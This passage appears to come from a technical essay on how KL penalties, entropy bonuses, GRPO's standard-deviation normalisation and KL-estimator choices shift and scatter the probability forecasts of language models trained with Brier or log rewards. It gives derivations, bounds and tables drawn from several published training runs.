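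A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good calibration on new questions either. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained models to output option probabilities directly, using the sum of the log and Brier scores. Their main model passes its input through the same layers up to eight times. Its ECE rose from 0.082 after three passes to 0.093 after eight, because its confidence kept rising after most answers had stopped changing. Antunes and colleagues used the same two scores for multiple-choice decisions, and before temperature scaling their model averaged 86.5 percent confidence and 67.8 percent accuracy. These errors of 8 to 19 points are far larger than the 2-point shift that a KL penalty with β = 0.04 causes in the example above.

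## Penalties and corrections that keep the truthful report optimal

KL penalties and entropy bonuses shift forecasts because they favor some reports over others regardless of the outcome. Some penalties don't have this effect, and a developer who wants to keep one that does can often limit or undo the shift.

### When a penalty is harmless

Let C(q) be the expected penalty for reporting q. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, reporting the belief p gives a higher expected reward than any other report. Reporting p remains optimal after the penalty is subtracted if C(p) is no larger than C(q) for every other q. This condition holds if the penalty is the same for every report or is smallest at p.

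A fixed bonus for ending the answer in the required format is an example of the first case, provided that every report can earn it. The second case is harder to arrange because the developer doesn't know the belief. A penalty that depends only on the report has to be the same for every report to keep the truthful report optimal for every belief.

Two kinds of penalty keep the truthful report optimal. The first depends on the outcome and is itself a proper scoring rule, such as the log score that Gan and colleagues added to a Brier score. The second applies only to reports that could not be anyone's belief, if the model is able to make such reports.

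In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate a 75% chance". A second model reads the paragraph and gives a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer. Because this model rates each answer separately, its probabilities need not add up to 1, and the log reward alone would favour giving every answer 100 percent. Band and colleagues therefore subtract λ × |1 − Z|, where Z is the sum of the probabilities, and prove that the resulting reward is strictly proper for any λ above 1.

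The proof compares the truth with a forecast whose probabilities sum to Z. An inequality for sums of logarithms shows that the truth's expected log reward is higher by at least −log Z (a negative number if Z is above 1). Including the penalty, the truth's advantage is at least

−log Z + λ|1 − Z|.

If Z is below 1, both terms are positive. If Z is exactly 1, the penalty is zero and the log reward is proper as usual. If Z is above 1, log Z is less than Z − 1, so the penalty exceeds the gain from inflating the probabilities as long as λ is at least 1. For example, raising forecasts of 90 and 10 percent to 99 and 11 percent gains log 1.1, or 0.095, and incurs a penalty of 0.1λ. Inflation would therefore raise the reward at λ = 0.5 but lower it at λ = 5, the value Band and colleagues used.

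This penalty is zero whenever the forecast probabilities sum to 1, as the true probabilities always do. The full objective also has a KL penalty with β = 0.1, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the reference model's forecasts had a mean of 0.70 and a spread of 0.10, as in the earlier examples, the log-reward formula would give a pull weight of 0.67.

### Replacing the reference model after each round

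A KL penalty has less lasting effect if the reference model moves. Suppose that training runs in rounds, each round reaches its optimum, and the developer then makes the current policy the new reference model. The first round gives

π₁ ∝ π₀ × exp(R/β).

The second round tilts π₁ instead of π₀, so

π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(R/β) ∝ π₀ × exp(2R/β).

After T rounds the exponent is TR/β, which is the optimum for a single penalty of β/T toward the original model. For the Brier reward with β = 0.04 and s = 0.10, a belief of 0.90 and a reference average of 0.70, the results are:

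| Rounds | Equivalent β | Pull weight | Mean report | Standard deviation of reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.014 |

If β changes between rounds, the values of 1/β add. One round at β = 0.04 and one at β = 0.01 give 25 + 100 = 125, which is equivalent to one round at β = 0.008.

Repeated training rounds also weaken the bias toward round numbers. In the earlier example, the reference model reported 90 a thousand times as often as 87. With a belief of 0.87, one round at β = 0.001 multiplied the odds of 87 against 90 by only 2.5. Eight rounds multiply them by more than a thousand, so 87 becomes the more common report.

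An entropy bonus behaves differently because it always pulls toward the same uniform distribution. With both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each round raises the previous policy to the power β/(α + β) before tilting it toward higher reward. At β = 0.005 and α = 0.001, that power is 5/6, and after ten rounds the exponent on the original reference model is 0.16. The pull toward the original model eventually disappears, but the bonus keeps the reports scattered with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, however many rounds follow.

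A moving reference still limits how far the policy can travel in one round. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit in asynchronous training, where an older copy of the model generates the answers while the current one learns from them. The older copy is also the KL reference, so the penalty keeps the learner close to the policy whose answers it is learning from, and the reference changes whenever the developer refreshes that copy. With capped importance weights, the method had the best final results on all six of the paper's agentic tasks, which included shopping, games and software engineering. None of these tasks involved forecasting, but the results show that a penalty can stabilise training without tying the policy permanently to its starting point. The drawback is that nothing pulls the policy back if small errors accumulate over many rounds.

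### Decay, occasional resets and early stopping

A developer can also keep the original reference model and reduce β to zero during training. In theory, the truthful report is then optimal in the last stage because there is no penalty. In practice, the policy needs time to reach that optimum, as it does in a run without any penalty.

A simple model of training makes the comparison concrete. Suppose that each update multiplies a report's probability by exp(expected reward), and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t updates from the reference model, the policy is

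π ∝ π₀ × exp(tR).

With a step size of 1, the policy after t updates is exactly the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β = 1/t. Stopping after 100 updates therefore has the same effect as training to convergence with β = 0.01, even though the objective contains no penalty. With a step size of η, the equivalent coefficient is 1/(ηt).

A KL penalty subtracts β log(π/π₀) from the reward at each update. The table compares six schedules, all with a step size of 1 and the same belief and reference model as before. Every run except the final one lasts 1,000 updates.

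| Schedule | Equivalent β | Pull weight | Mean report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.04, fixed reference | 0.040 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.04, one reset halfway | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.04, reset every 100 updates | 0.004 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| β falls evenly from 0.04 to 0, fixed reference | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| No penalty | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| No penalty, stopped after 100 updates | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

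The decaying penalty ends at zero but leaves about four times as much pull as training with no penalty, because it undid part of the progress for most of the run. Another few hundred updates at β = 0 would remove much of the difference. A single reset only halves the equivalent coefficient. Frequent resets work about as well as decay here, and they keep some restraint until the end of training.

In real training, an ordinary policy gradient changes the probability of rare reports more slowly than that of common ones. If the reference model reports 90 in 1 percent of runs, progress toward 90 starts about twenty times more slowly than if it reported 90 in 20 percent of runs. After the same number of updates, the remaining pull can therefore be larger than the table suggests.

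Choosing the stopping point by measurement is safer than relying on a formula. Band and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps, took the five checkpoints with the highest validation reward, and kept the one with the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions. The method needs enough validation questions to tell the checkpoints apart, and it fails if training never produced a good one.

### How the code estimates the divergence

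The results so far assume that the code penalizes the KL divergence it is supposed to penalize. It can't compute this divergence exactly, because that would require a sum over all possible texts, so it estimates it from the texts the policy generated. Let r be the reference model's probability for a sampled text divided by the policy's. Three estimates are common:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

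On average, k1 and k3 equal the KL divergence. The k2 estimate is slightly biased but varies less than k1 in small samples. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or put it in the loss and differentiate it. The choice matters because an estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient.

For a forecast that is a single draw from the policy, the choices have these effects:

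| Estimate and placement | Expected effect on training |
| --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | The intended KL penalty |
| k1 in the loss | No penalty, only added noise |
| k2 in the loss | The intended KL penalty |
| k3 in the loss | A penalty on the reversed divergence, KL(π₀, π) |
| k3 in the reward | An objective with no maximum |

The second row means that a developer can set β = 0.1 and get no shift. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested this configuration by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Training was often unstable, but when it was stable, the Qwen model performed about as well as it did without a penalty.

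The k3 estimate in the loss matters most in practice, because GRPO made it popular. Tang and Munos show that it converges to

π(q) = β × π₀(q) ÷ (λ − R(q)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward now sits in a denominator instead of an exponent, so bad reports become rare much more slowly as β falls. Take the reference model that reports 70 in 80 percent of runs and 90 in the rest, with a belief of 0.9. At β = 0.1, the policy reports 90 in 28 percent of runs, almost the same as the 27 percent under the intended penalty. At β = 0.005 it does so in 90 percent of runs, compared with 99.9 percent.

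For a bell-shaped reference distribution with a spread of 0.10, the average forecast at β = 0.005 is 0.87 with k3 in the loss and 0.86 with the intended penalty. But about 4 percent of single forecasts fall below 0.70 with k3, compared with 0.02 percent with the intended penalty. A user who asks once is therefore much more likely with k3 to get a forecast close to the original model's.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the same kind of optimum from GRPO's objective. With large groups and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, λ equals β plus the policy's average reward. Since λ must exceed the reward of every report the policy can give, the average reward must be within β of the best available. If the reference model gives any probability to reporting the belief itself, misreporting therefore lowers the average Brier reward by less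 than β.

Vojnovic and Yun find that, with the division, a coefficient of β acts like β times the standard deviation of the rewards. If the standard deviation is 0.02, a coefficient of 0.04 acts like 0.0008. The penalty also weakens as the policy becomes more consistent, since its rewards then vary less. The weaker penalty doesn't justify keeping the division, which itself pushes forecasts toward 0 and 1. To restore the exponential formula, they remove the division and weight the penalty by the ratio of the text's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. A small difference remains, because a group of eight answers shrinks the reward by one eighth, which is equivalent to making β about 14 percent larger.

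The last row of the table describes a more serious error. Working out the expected gradient for a single draw shows that training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀) + β × KL(π₀, π).

The final term grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving one of the reference model's common reports approaches zero, so it in effect rewards the policy for abandoning those reports. This fits the experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators*, where both models partly or completely collapsed at every coefficient from 0.05 to 1.

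For longer texts, as with the entropy bonus, differentiating token by token gives only part of the gradient. The table's results for k2 and k3 in the loss then hold for the forecast token after a given piece of reasoning, but not for the whole text. Putting k1 in the reward avoids this problem. On Qwen2.5-7B with β = 0.05, this produced average relative gains over k3 in the loss of 6 percent on mathematics tests and 19 percent on science questions. On Llama the larger gain was in mathematics. These scores measure correct answers and do not directly measure calibration.

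All these results also require the samples to come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that even k2 has a biased gradient when an older policy generated the text, though its bias is generally smaller than that of k1 or k3 in the loss. A developer applying the pull weight formula to a real run should check the estimator, its placement and the age of the samples before looking at β.

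### A larger reward scale

The simplest correction is to multiply the reward by a constant. At β = 0.04 and s = 0.10, a factor of 10 lowers the pull weight from 0.67 to 0.17, and a factor of 100 lowers it to 0.02.

Scaling up the reward is equivalent to reducing the penalty, and it weakens the restraint on the reasoning as much as on the forecast. It also makes each update larger unless the developer lowers the learning rate, and it changes the balance with any other rewards, such as one for correct answers. Under standard GRPO it has no effect, because multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the group's standard deviation by 10, and dividing by that standard deviation cancels the change.

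### Exempting the forecast from the penalty

A more targeted correction keeps the KL penalty on the reasoning but removes it from the tokens that state the forecast. Let c be the reasoning and p(c) the belief it supports. The objective is then

expected reward − β × KL(π(c), π₀(c)).

Once the reasoning is fixed, the penalty is the same for every report, so this meets the condition for a harmless penalty. The best report is p(c), without any shift or scatter. The best distribution of reasoning is

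π*(c) ∝ π₀(c) × exp(−p(c)(1 − p(c))/β).

The penalty still affects which reasoning the model writes and may prevent it from learning better ways to use its information. The forecast is then truthful but reflects a less informed belief. Any entropy bonus needs the same exemption, or the forecasts will still scatter.

The forecast may contradict the reasoning before it. Suppose the reference model usually ends its reasoning with "so the chance is about 70 percent", but the trained model's belief is 0.9 whatever the reasoning. The penalty then preserves that sentence, while the exempt tokens after it correctly report 90 percent. A developer could extend the exemption to the concluding sentences, although it isn't always clear where the conclusion starts.

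Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, also separate the reasoning from the forecast, but by a different method. They train a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast the winner of an American football game in progress. In one version, they block the gradient from the reasoning tokens and train only the forecast. This resembles a very large penalty on the reasoning and none on the forecast, except that the two share weights, so the reasoning can still change indirectly. They report that the forecast still followed from the reasoning, whereas ordinary training had corrupted the reasoning. A version that forecasts without reasoning matched the calibration of the betting market.

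This success can't be credited to the separation alone, because Singh and colleagues also replaced the single outcome with a less noisy target, the share of past teams that won from a similar position. This is possible in football, which has many comparable situations, but not for most political or economic questions.

### Starting from a calibrated reference model

Starting from a calibrated reference model removes the inherited miscalibration at any β, but not the shift from missing detail.

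Band and colleagues built such a starting point. For each of 10,000 queries, they sampled eight answers from the base model and had Claude summarise them in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the summaries and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference model.

Before reinforcement learning, when people read the model's paragraphs and estimated the chance that the answer was right, their estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.163. After reinforcement learning, the ECE was 0.116, and accuracy had risen from 57 to 60 percent. A comparison model trained only for factual accuracy had an ECE of 0.404. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the before and after ECEs overlap slightly, but the ECE also fell from 0.301 to 0.266 on a held-out biography-writing task. So training improved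 calibration despite a KL penalty with β = 0.1. The experiment doesn't show how much further the ECE would have fallen with a smaller penalty, although Band and colleagues tried a wide range of coefficients and found that 0.1 worked best.

Recalibrating the reference model requires an extra dataset and an extra round of training. Fine-tuning on averaged answers may also make the model more consistent from run to run, and a smaller spread strengthens the pull toward its reports. At β = 0.005, reducing the spread from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the pull weight from 0.20 to 0.50. With beliefs of 0.90 and 0.50 and a calibrated reference report of 0.70, the mean reports move from 0.86 and 0.54 to 0.80 and 0.60. Ignoring scatter, the ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.10, even though the reference model is perfectly calibrated in both cases. A developer who recalibrates the reference model should therefore measure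 its spread again before choosing β.

### A separately trained confidence readout

Another correction reads the forecast from token probabilities instead of from sampled text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CREDO. The model writes an answer and an analysis of how confident it is, followed by a slot for its confidence. Two tokens are reserved for this slot, and the forecast is the probability of the first divided by the combined probability of both. Training directly reduces the squared error of this forecast, while reinforcement learning trains the answer and the analysis.

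The readout is calculated rather than sampled, so random scatter adds no loss once the text before the slot is fixed. The readout can also take any value between 0 and 1, whereas Fan and colleagues found that written confidences clustered on a handful of numbers, even in a model they had not yet trained.

Their policy objective contains no KL term, so nothing pulls the readout toward a reference model. But their training target introduces a pull of its own. It mixes the correctness of an answer, with weight γ, and the average correctness of the group of answers to the same question. If μ is the chance that this answer is right and a is the average chance over the model's answers to the question, the best readout is

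λμ + (1 − λ)a, with λ = γ + (1 − γ)/G,

where G is the group size. (This λ is unrelated to the earlier ones.) With γ = 0.5 and groups of eight, λ is 0.56. An answer with a 90 percent chance of being right, on a question where the average is 60 percent, gets a readout of 77 percent. The mixture makes the target less noisy, and setting γ to 1 removes the pull.

Forecasts of events don't have this problem. Every answer in the group concerns the same event, so they all have the same outcome. The group average equals that outcome, so the mixture changes nothing and doesn't reduce the noise either.

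Fan and colleagues report the best accuracy and calibration among the methods they compared on mathematics and code. The main practical drawback for forecasting is that the user's software needs access to the token probabilities, which text-only interfaces do not provide. The software also has to insert the number into the answer for readers to see it.

### Inverting the shift after training

If the reports follow the pull weight formula, a developer can leave the penalty in place and solve for the belief afterwards:

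belief = (mean report − w × reference average) ÷ (1 − w).

With a mean report of 0.86, a reference average of 0.70 and w = 0.20, the correction gives (0.86 − 0.14)/0.80 = 0.90. It requires no retraining, but the developer has to keep the reference model and run both models several times on each question.

A simpler method is to fit one curve that converts reports into observed frequencies, without using the reference model. This works only if questions with the same report need the same correction. Suppose w is 0.5 and the policy's mean report is 0.80 on two groups of questions. In the first group, the reference average is 0.70 and the belief is 0.90. In the second, these values are swapped. If the groups are equally large and the beliefs are calibrated, 80 percent of the events happen, so the curve leaves the reports at 0.80 even though every forecast is ten points off. Only the reference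 model's forecasts on each question can separate the two groups.

Long texts are even harder to recalibrate. Band and colleagues point out that standard recalibration doesn't apply to a paragraph that makes several claims and expresses its confidence in each one in words.

Even with the reference model available, the inversion magnifies sampling noise. If the developer averages n reports from each model, the standard deviation of the recovered belief is

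s × √((w + w²)/n) ÷ (1 − w).

With s = 0.10 and ten reports from each model, the noise is a tolerable 1.9 percentage points at w = 0.20. At w = 0.67 it is 10 points, almost as large as the 13-point shift the developer wants to remove, and reducing it to 2 points would take 250 reports from each model. For a reference model with s = 0.02 and β = 0.04, w is 0.98 and the noise is 45 points, so many of the recovered beliefs would lie below 0 or above 1.

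The pull weight is also uncertain, because it varies with the reference spread on each question and because early stopping, resets or a k3 estimator can make the nominal β misleading. A developer with enough resolved questions can instead estimate the correction by regressing outcomes on the average reports of the policy and the reference model. If w = 0.20 and beliefs are calibrated, the coefficients should be 1.25 for the policy and −0.25 for the reference model. With only a few runs per question, noise in the averages biases both coefficients.

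## How large the shift is in actual training runs

To apply the pull weight formula to a published run, we need to know how much the reference model's reports vary on a single question, which papers often omit. A cruder calculation needs only the reference model's probability of giving the truthful report, and it works whatever the shape of the distribution.

### A bound for any reference model

For a single question with the Brier reward and a belief p that does not depend on the reasoning, let r be the probability that the reference model reports exactly p. A policy could copy the reference model but produce only the texts that end in p. Each of these texts becomes 1/r times as likely, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/r), however long the texts are. Because it always reports the belief, the policy earns the highest expected Brier reward, minus a KL penalty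 of β log(1/r).

The best policy must do at least as well. Leaving out p(1 − p), which every policy loses, this means

average of (q − p)² + β × KL(best policy, reference) ≤ β log(1/r).

The divergence is never negative, so we can drop it. Taking the square root gives

root-mean-square gap between report and belief ≤ √(β log(1/r)).

| Reference probability of the truthful report, r | β = 0.001 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.04 |
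| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

The root-mean-square gap combines the shift in the average report with the scatter around it, so neither can exceed the bound. Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly as the truthful report becomes rarer. Cutting r from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises the bound by only about half.

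The bound is loose. In the earlier example, with a belief of 0.90, a reference average of 0.70, a spread of 0.10 and β = 0.005, the actual gap is 6 points. The bound is 16 points, because the reference model reports exactly 90 percent in about 0.5 percent of runs. We can tighten the bound by also accepting reports near the belief. If the reference model reports within d of p with probability r, then by the same argument the bound is √(d² + β log(1/r)). With d = 0.05, r is about 6 percent and the bound falls to 13 points.

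Under the log reward, misreporting lowers the expected reward by at least 2(q − p)², by Pinsker's inequality. This divides the bound on the shift by √2, to about 4 points at β = 0.001 and r = 0.05.

If the code puts the k3 estimate of the divergence in the loss, the limit from the previous section applies instead. With large groups and no division by the standard deviation, misreporting lowers the average Brier reward by less than β, so the gap is below √β for any r above zero. This upper bound is 3, 7 and 20 percentage points for the three coefficients in the table.

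An entropy bonus over 101 possible reports adds at most α log 101 under the square root, as in Shen's bound. With α = 0.001, β = 0.005 and r = 0.05, this raises the limit from 12 to 14 points. If the bonus applies to whole texts, the extra term can again be too large for the bound to be useful.

If the beliefs are calibrated, the expected calibration error (ECE) is at most the average distance between report and belief, so these bounds also apply to ECE. But a low ECE does not imply a small shift, because opposite shifts can cancel.

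### The coefficient relative to the reward

The effect of β depends only on its size relative to the reward, so comparing β across papers requires a common scale. If misreporting by a small amount lowers the expected reward by a(q − p)², the *effective coefficient* is β/a, the value that would have about the same effect under the ordinary Brier reward.

For the Brier reward, a is 1. Some papers add up the squared errors for both answers to a yes/no question, so a is 2 and a stated β of 0.04 acts like 0.02. If the Brier reward has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward, as in the runs of Rodriguez and Rohrbach, β acts ten times larger. For the log reward, a is 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a belief of 50 percent and 5.6 at 90 percent.

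Standard GRPO in effect multiplies β by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which depends on the outcome. If the reported probabilities vary around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.045, the Brier rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.009 when the event happens and 0.081 when it does not. A stated β of 0.005 therefore acts like about 0.00005 in the first case and 0.0004 in the second.

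The division also distorts the reward, because it scales the two outcomes differently. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that training behaves roughly as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to questions with more than two outcomes and points out that the distortion can flatten a forecast as well as sharpen it.

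For a yes/no question with reports clustered around q, the standard deviation of the scores when the event doesn't happen is q/(1 − q) times the standard deviation when it does, under any smooth proper scoring rule. Training therefore pushes the reports toward odds equal to the belief's odds multiplied by q/(1 − q). If the belief is 70 percent and the reports cluster at 70 percent, the target is about 84 percent. Once the reports get there, the target becomes about 93 percent, and so on. Unless the belief is 50 percent, the reports drift toward 0 or 1.

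Only a very large KL penalty could stop this drift. In the bell curve approximation, the mean report settles s × (2p − 1)/β above the reference model's average. With a belief of 0.7 and s = 0.10, keeping the mean report within 20 points of that average requires a β of at least 0.2.

### Runs with a KL coefficient of 0.001

Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on synthetic data, where they knew the true probabilities. They created 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own chance of a "yes", drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The "language model" was a table of adjustable parameters. For each category, it output one of 99 tokens, which represented the probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, and received the log reward.

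Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to 1 percent for every category with a true probability below 50 percent and to 99 percent for every category above it. The ECE was 0.239, about what one would expect, since probabilities spread evenly above 50 percent average 75 percent, 24 points below a forecast of 99 percent. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the ECE was 0.002. RLOO and PPO, which don't divide by it either, reached 0.002 and 0.005.

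Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Reinforcement learning code often uses it when taking several gradient steps on one batch of answers. Clipping introduces some bias in principle, but when they took ten steps per batch instead of one, the ECE of the three well-calibrated methods rose by at most 0.003. ECE was the same with a clipping threshold of 0.2 as with a much tighter one of 0.001.

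They list no KL penalty for the synthetic task, so it tests the theory for training without a penalty. Their second experiment trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The data came from experiments that use CRISPR to lower the activity of one gene, called a perturbation, and then measure the activity of all genes in individual cells. The model had to forecast whether a given perturbation would strongly affect the activity pattern of 15 marker genes. It answered with a percentage from 1 to 99 and again received the log reward. Half of the examples showed strong effects, and the test set contained only perturbations that the model had not seen in training.

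| Algorithm | ECE | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.67 |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.68 |

The model trained with standard GRPO was close to maximally overconfident. If it had always assigned 99 percent probability to its preferred answer, its ECE would have been about 0.32. Its validation reward had begun to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec took it from the same late stage of training as the others to see where it would end up. A developer who stopped at the best checkpoint might find a smaller error.

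The other three results partly limit how large the KL penalty's effect could be. The bound for the log reward is 4 points at r = 0.05 and 6 points at r = 0.001, so it doesn't rule out that the penalty caused the whole ECE of about 0.04. The more precise formula suggests a much smaller share. With a reference spread of 0.10, the pull weight is 0.02, so a reference average 20 points from the belief would shift the mean report by less than half a point. With a spread of 0.02, the pull weight is 0.34, and the same gap would produce a shift of 7 points. The measured ECE makes a shift that large unlikely on most questions, unless shifts in opposite directions cancelled.

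Some of the ECE is also due to chance. The test set had about 1,400 questions with four forecasts each, or roughly 140 questions in each of ten groups, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03. A true error of about 3 points in every group would be enough to produce the measured values. Some of that error probably comes from slightly inaccurate beliefs about unseen genes, which would occur at any β.

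PPO, RLOO and the modified GRPO used the same KL coefficient, so we can't infer from their similar results how the ECE would change with β. The results do show that a model trained with a coefficient of 0.001 can have an ECE of a few points, at least under the log reward. Under that reward, the effective coefficient is between a fifth and a half of the stated one for beliefs from 50 to about 90 percent.

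### News forecasts with a moving reference model

The runs of Turtel and colleagues are closer to everyday forecasting. They used the Brier reward, an initial β of 0.005, an α of 0.001 and a reference model reset at each outer iteration. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes let it learn the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
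| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax algorithm compares each reward with a baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Both trained models in the table learned from 10,000 real questions and 100,000 synthetic ones.

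With a fixed reference model and r = 0.05, the bound on the shift from the KL penalty alone would be 12 points. Resetting the reference model weakens this pull. If each of ten rounds reached its optimum, the equivalent coefficient would be 0.0005, and the pull weight at a spread of 0.10 would be about 0.02. The entropy bonus would still add about 2 points of scatter, but combining seven forecasts would remove most of it.

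These predicted shifts are too small for the test to confirm or reject. With 1,265 questions in ten groups, a calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, and a true error of 5 points in every group would give about 0.054. The 95 percent interval for the ReMax ensemble runs from 0.041 to 0.082. So the results are evidence against shifts of 10 points or more in a consistent direction, but they can't distinguish a shift of half a point from one of 3 points. They also provide little evidence about a fixed reference model with the same β.

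Under standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of forecasts were below 10 or above 90 percent, compared with 7.9 percent without the division. The stated β and α were the same in both cases, so they do not explain the difference. The share was 13.1 percent when Turtel and colleagues trained on the larger dataset and added penalties for gibberish, passages in other languages and answers without an explanation.

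The right share depends on how much information the model has, so 7.9 percent is not necessarily a sign of hedging. A forecaster with little information should rarely go above 90 percent. The trained models had a much higher Brier loss than the market, so they probably had less information, and calibrated forecasts from them should be less extreme than market prices. A simulated trading test fits this explanation. The ReMax ensemble's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than prices implied when those prices were between 40 and 60 percent, but its bets against the market did no better than chance when prices were close to 0 or 100 percent.

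### Runs with no penalty

Ye and colleagues set both coefficients to zero when they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search a news archive and forecast Polymarket events at several dates before each event was resolved. The questions often have more than two outcomes. The Brier loss is the sum of the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Training lowered the loss from 0.731 to 0.626 on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on the FutureX benchmark.

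This run also helps explain the results of Bereket and Leskovec. In the CRISPR experiment, dividing by the standard deviation both distorted the reward and weakened the KL penalty, so one could wonder which of the two caused the overconfidence. Ye and colleagues compared GRPO with and without the division when there was no penalty to weaken. These are the Brier losses after 39 training steps:

| Reward in training | With the division | Without the division |
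| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The division made the forecasts too extreme under both rewards, while the accuracy of the most likely outcome did not differ significantly. Part of the gap under the Brier reward comes from unusable answers, which got the worst possible score. Out of 3,188 answers, 121 were unusable with the division and 3 without it. Under the log reward, 10 were unusable with the division and 13 without it, and the gap was about as large. The distorted reward is therefore enough to cause the overconfidence.

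As a baseline in the same paper, Ye and colleagues reproduced OpenForecaster, an earlier method in which the model writes an answer and its confidence in it. The reward combined a Brier score on the confidence with a bonus for a correct answer. The run used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 and the frozen base model as its reference, and it had no entropy bonus. Training raised the Brier loss slightly, to 0.765, on Forecast-Dojo and lowered it to 0.583 on FutureX.

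The KL penalty can directly explain very little of the 0.139 difference between 0.765 and 0.626. This run used the low-variance estimate of the divergence, also called k3. If the k3 bound applies, misreporting the confidence lowers the Brier reward by less than 0.005. That is less than 0.01 on the scale of the benchmark, which counts the errors on all outcomes.

Other differences between the methods are more plausible causes. The OpenForecaster model learned from fixed sets of articles instead of searching for its own, and at test time it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. It also stated only one probability, so Ye and colleagues split the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. The penalty might still have hurt indirectly by limiting changes in the reasoning, which the bound does not cover.

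| Run | Reward | β | α | Reference model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bereket and Leskovec, without the division | Log | 0.001 | not stated | not stated | ECE 0.036 to 0.040 |
| Bereket and Leskovec, standard GRPO | Log | 0.001 | not stated | not stated | ECE 0.292 |
| Turtel and colleagues, GRPO without the division | Brier | 0.005 at the start | 0.001 | current policy, reset each outer iteration | ECE 0.089 before, 0.054 after |
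| Ye and colleagues, main run | Brier, all outcomes | 0 | 0 | none | Brier loss 0.731 before, 0.626 after |
| Ye and colleagues, OpenForecaster reproduction | Brier on confidence, plus correctness | 0.005 | 0 | frozen base model | Brier loss 0.731 before, 0.765 after |

The rows also differ in model, data and access to evidence, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of β. For the log reward and the coefficient of 0.1 that Band and colleagues used, the bound at r = 0.05 is 39 points, which is too loose to be informative.

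The length of training may matter more than a small KL penalty. In the comparison above, the unpenalised Brier run without the division had reached a loss of 0.673 after 39 steps, about halfway from the starting value of 0.731 to the main run's 0.626. If the two runs were otherwise similar, stopping at step 39 would have left the loss 0.047 higher. A KL penalty that shifts the mean report by 4 points and adds 4.5 points of scatter raises the loss on a yes/no question by about 0.007 on the same measure. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the gain from longer training comes from better searching rather than better reporting.

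### Changing the reward instead of the penalty

The effective coefficient depends on the reward as well as on β. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, varied the reward for models that answer a question and state their confidence. A correct answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), where c is the stated confidence. They show that a reward of this kind is proper, and gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, if

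f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c × h(c)

for some function h that is never positive, and if a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one at the lowest confidence.

For a belief p, the slope of the expected reward is then h(c)(c − p), so a small misreport lowers the expected reward by about ½|h(p)|(c − p)². The quantity a in the effective coefficient is therefore |h(p)|/2. The table applies this formula to some of their rewards. The last column gives the approximate pull weight of a KL penalty with β = 0.001 at a belief of 0.9, assuming a reference spread of 0.10.

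| Reward | a at a belief of 0.1 | a at a belief of 0.9 | Pull weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 1.41 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Brier plus correctness | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
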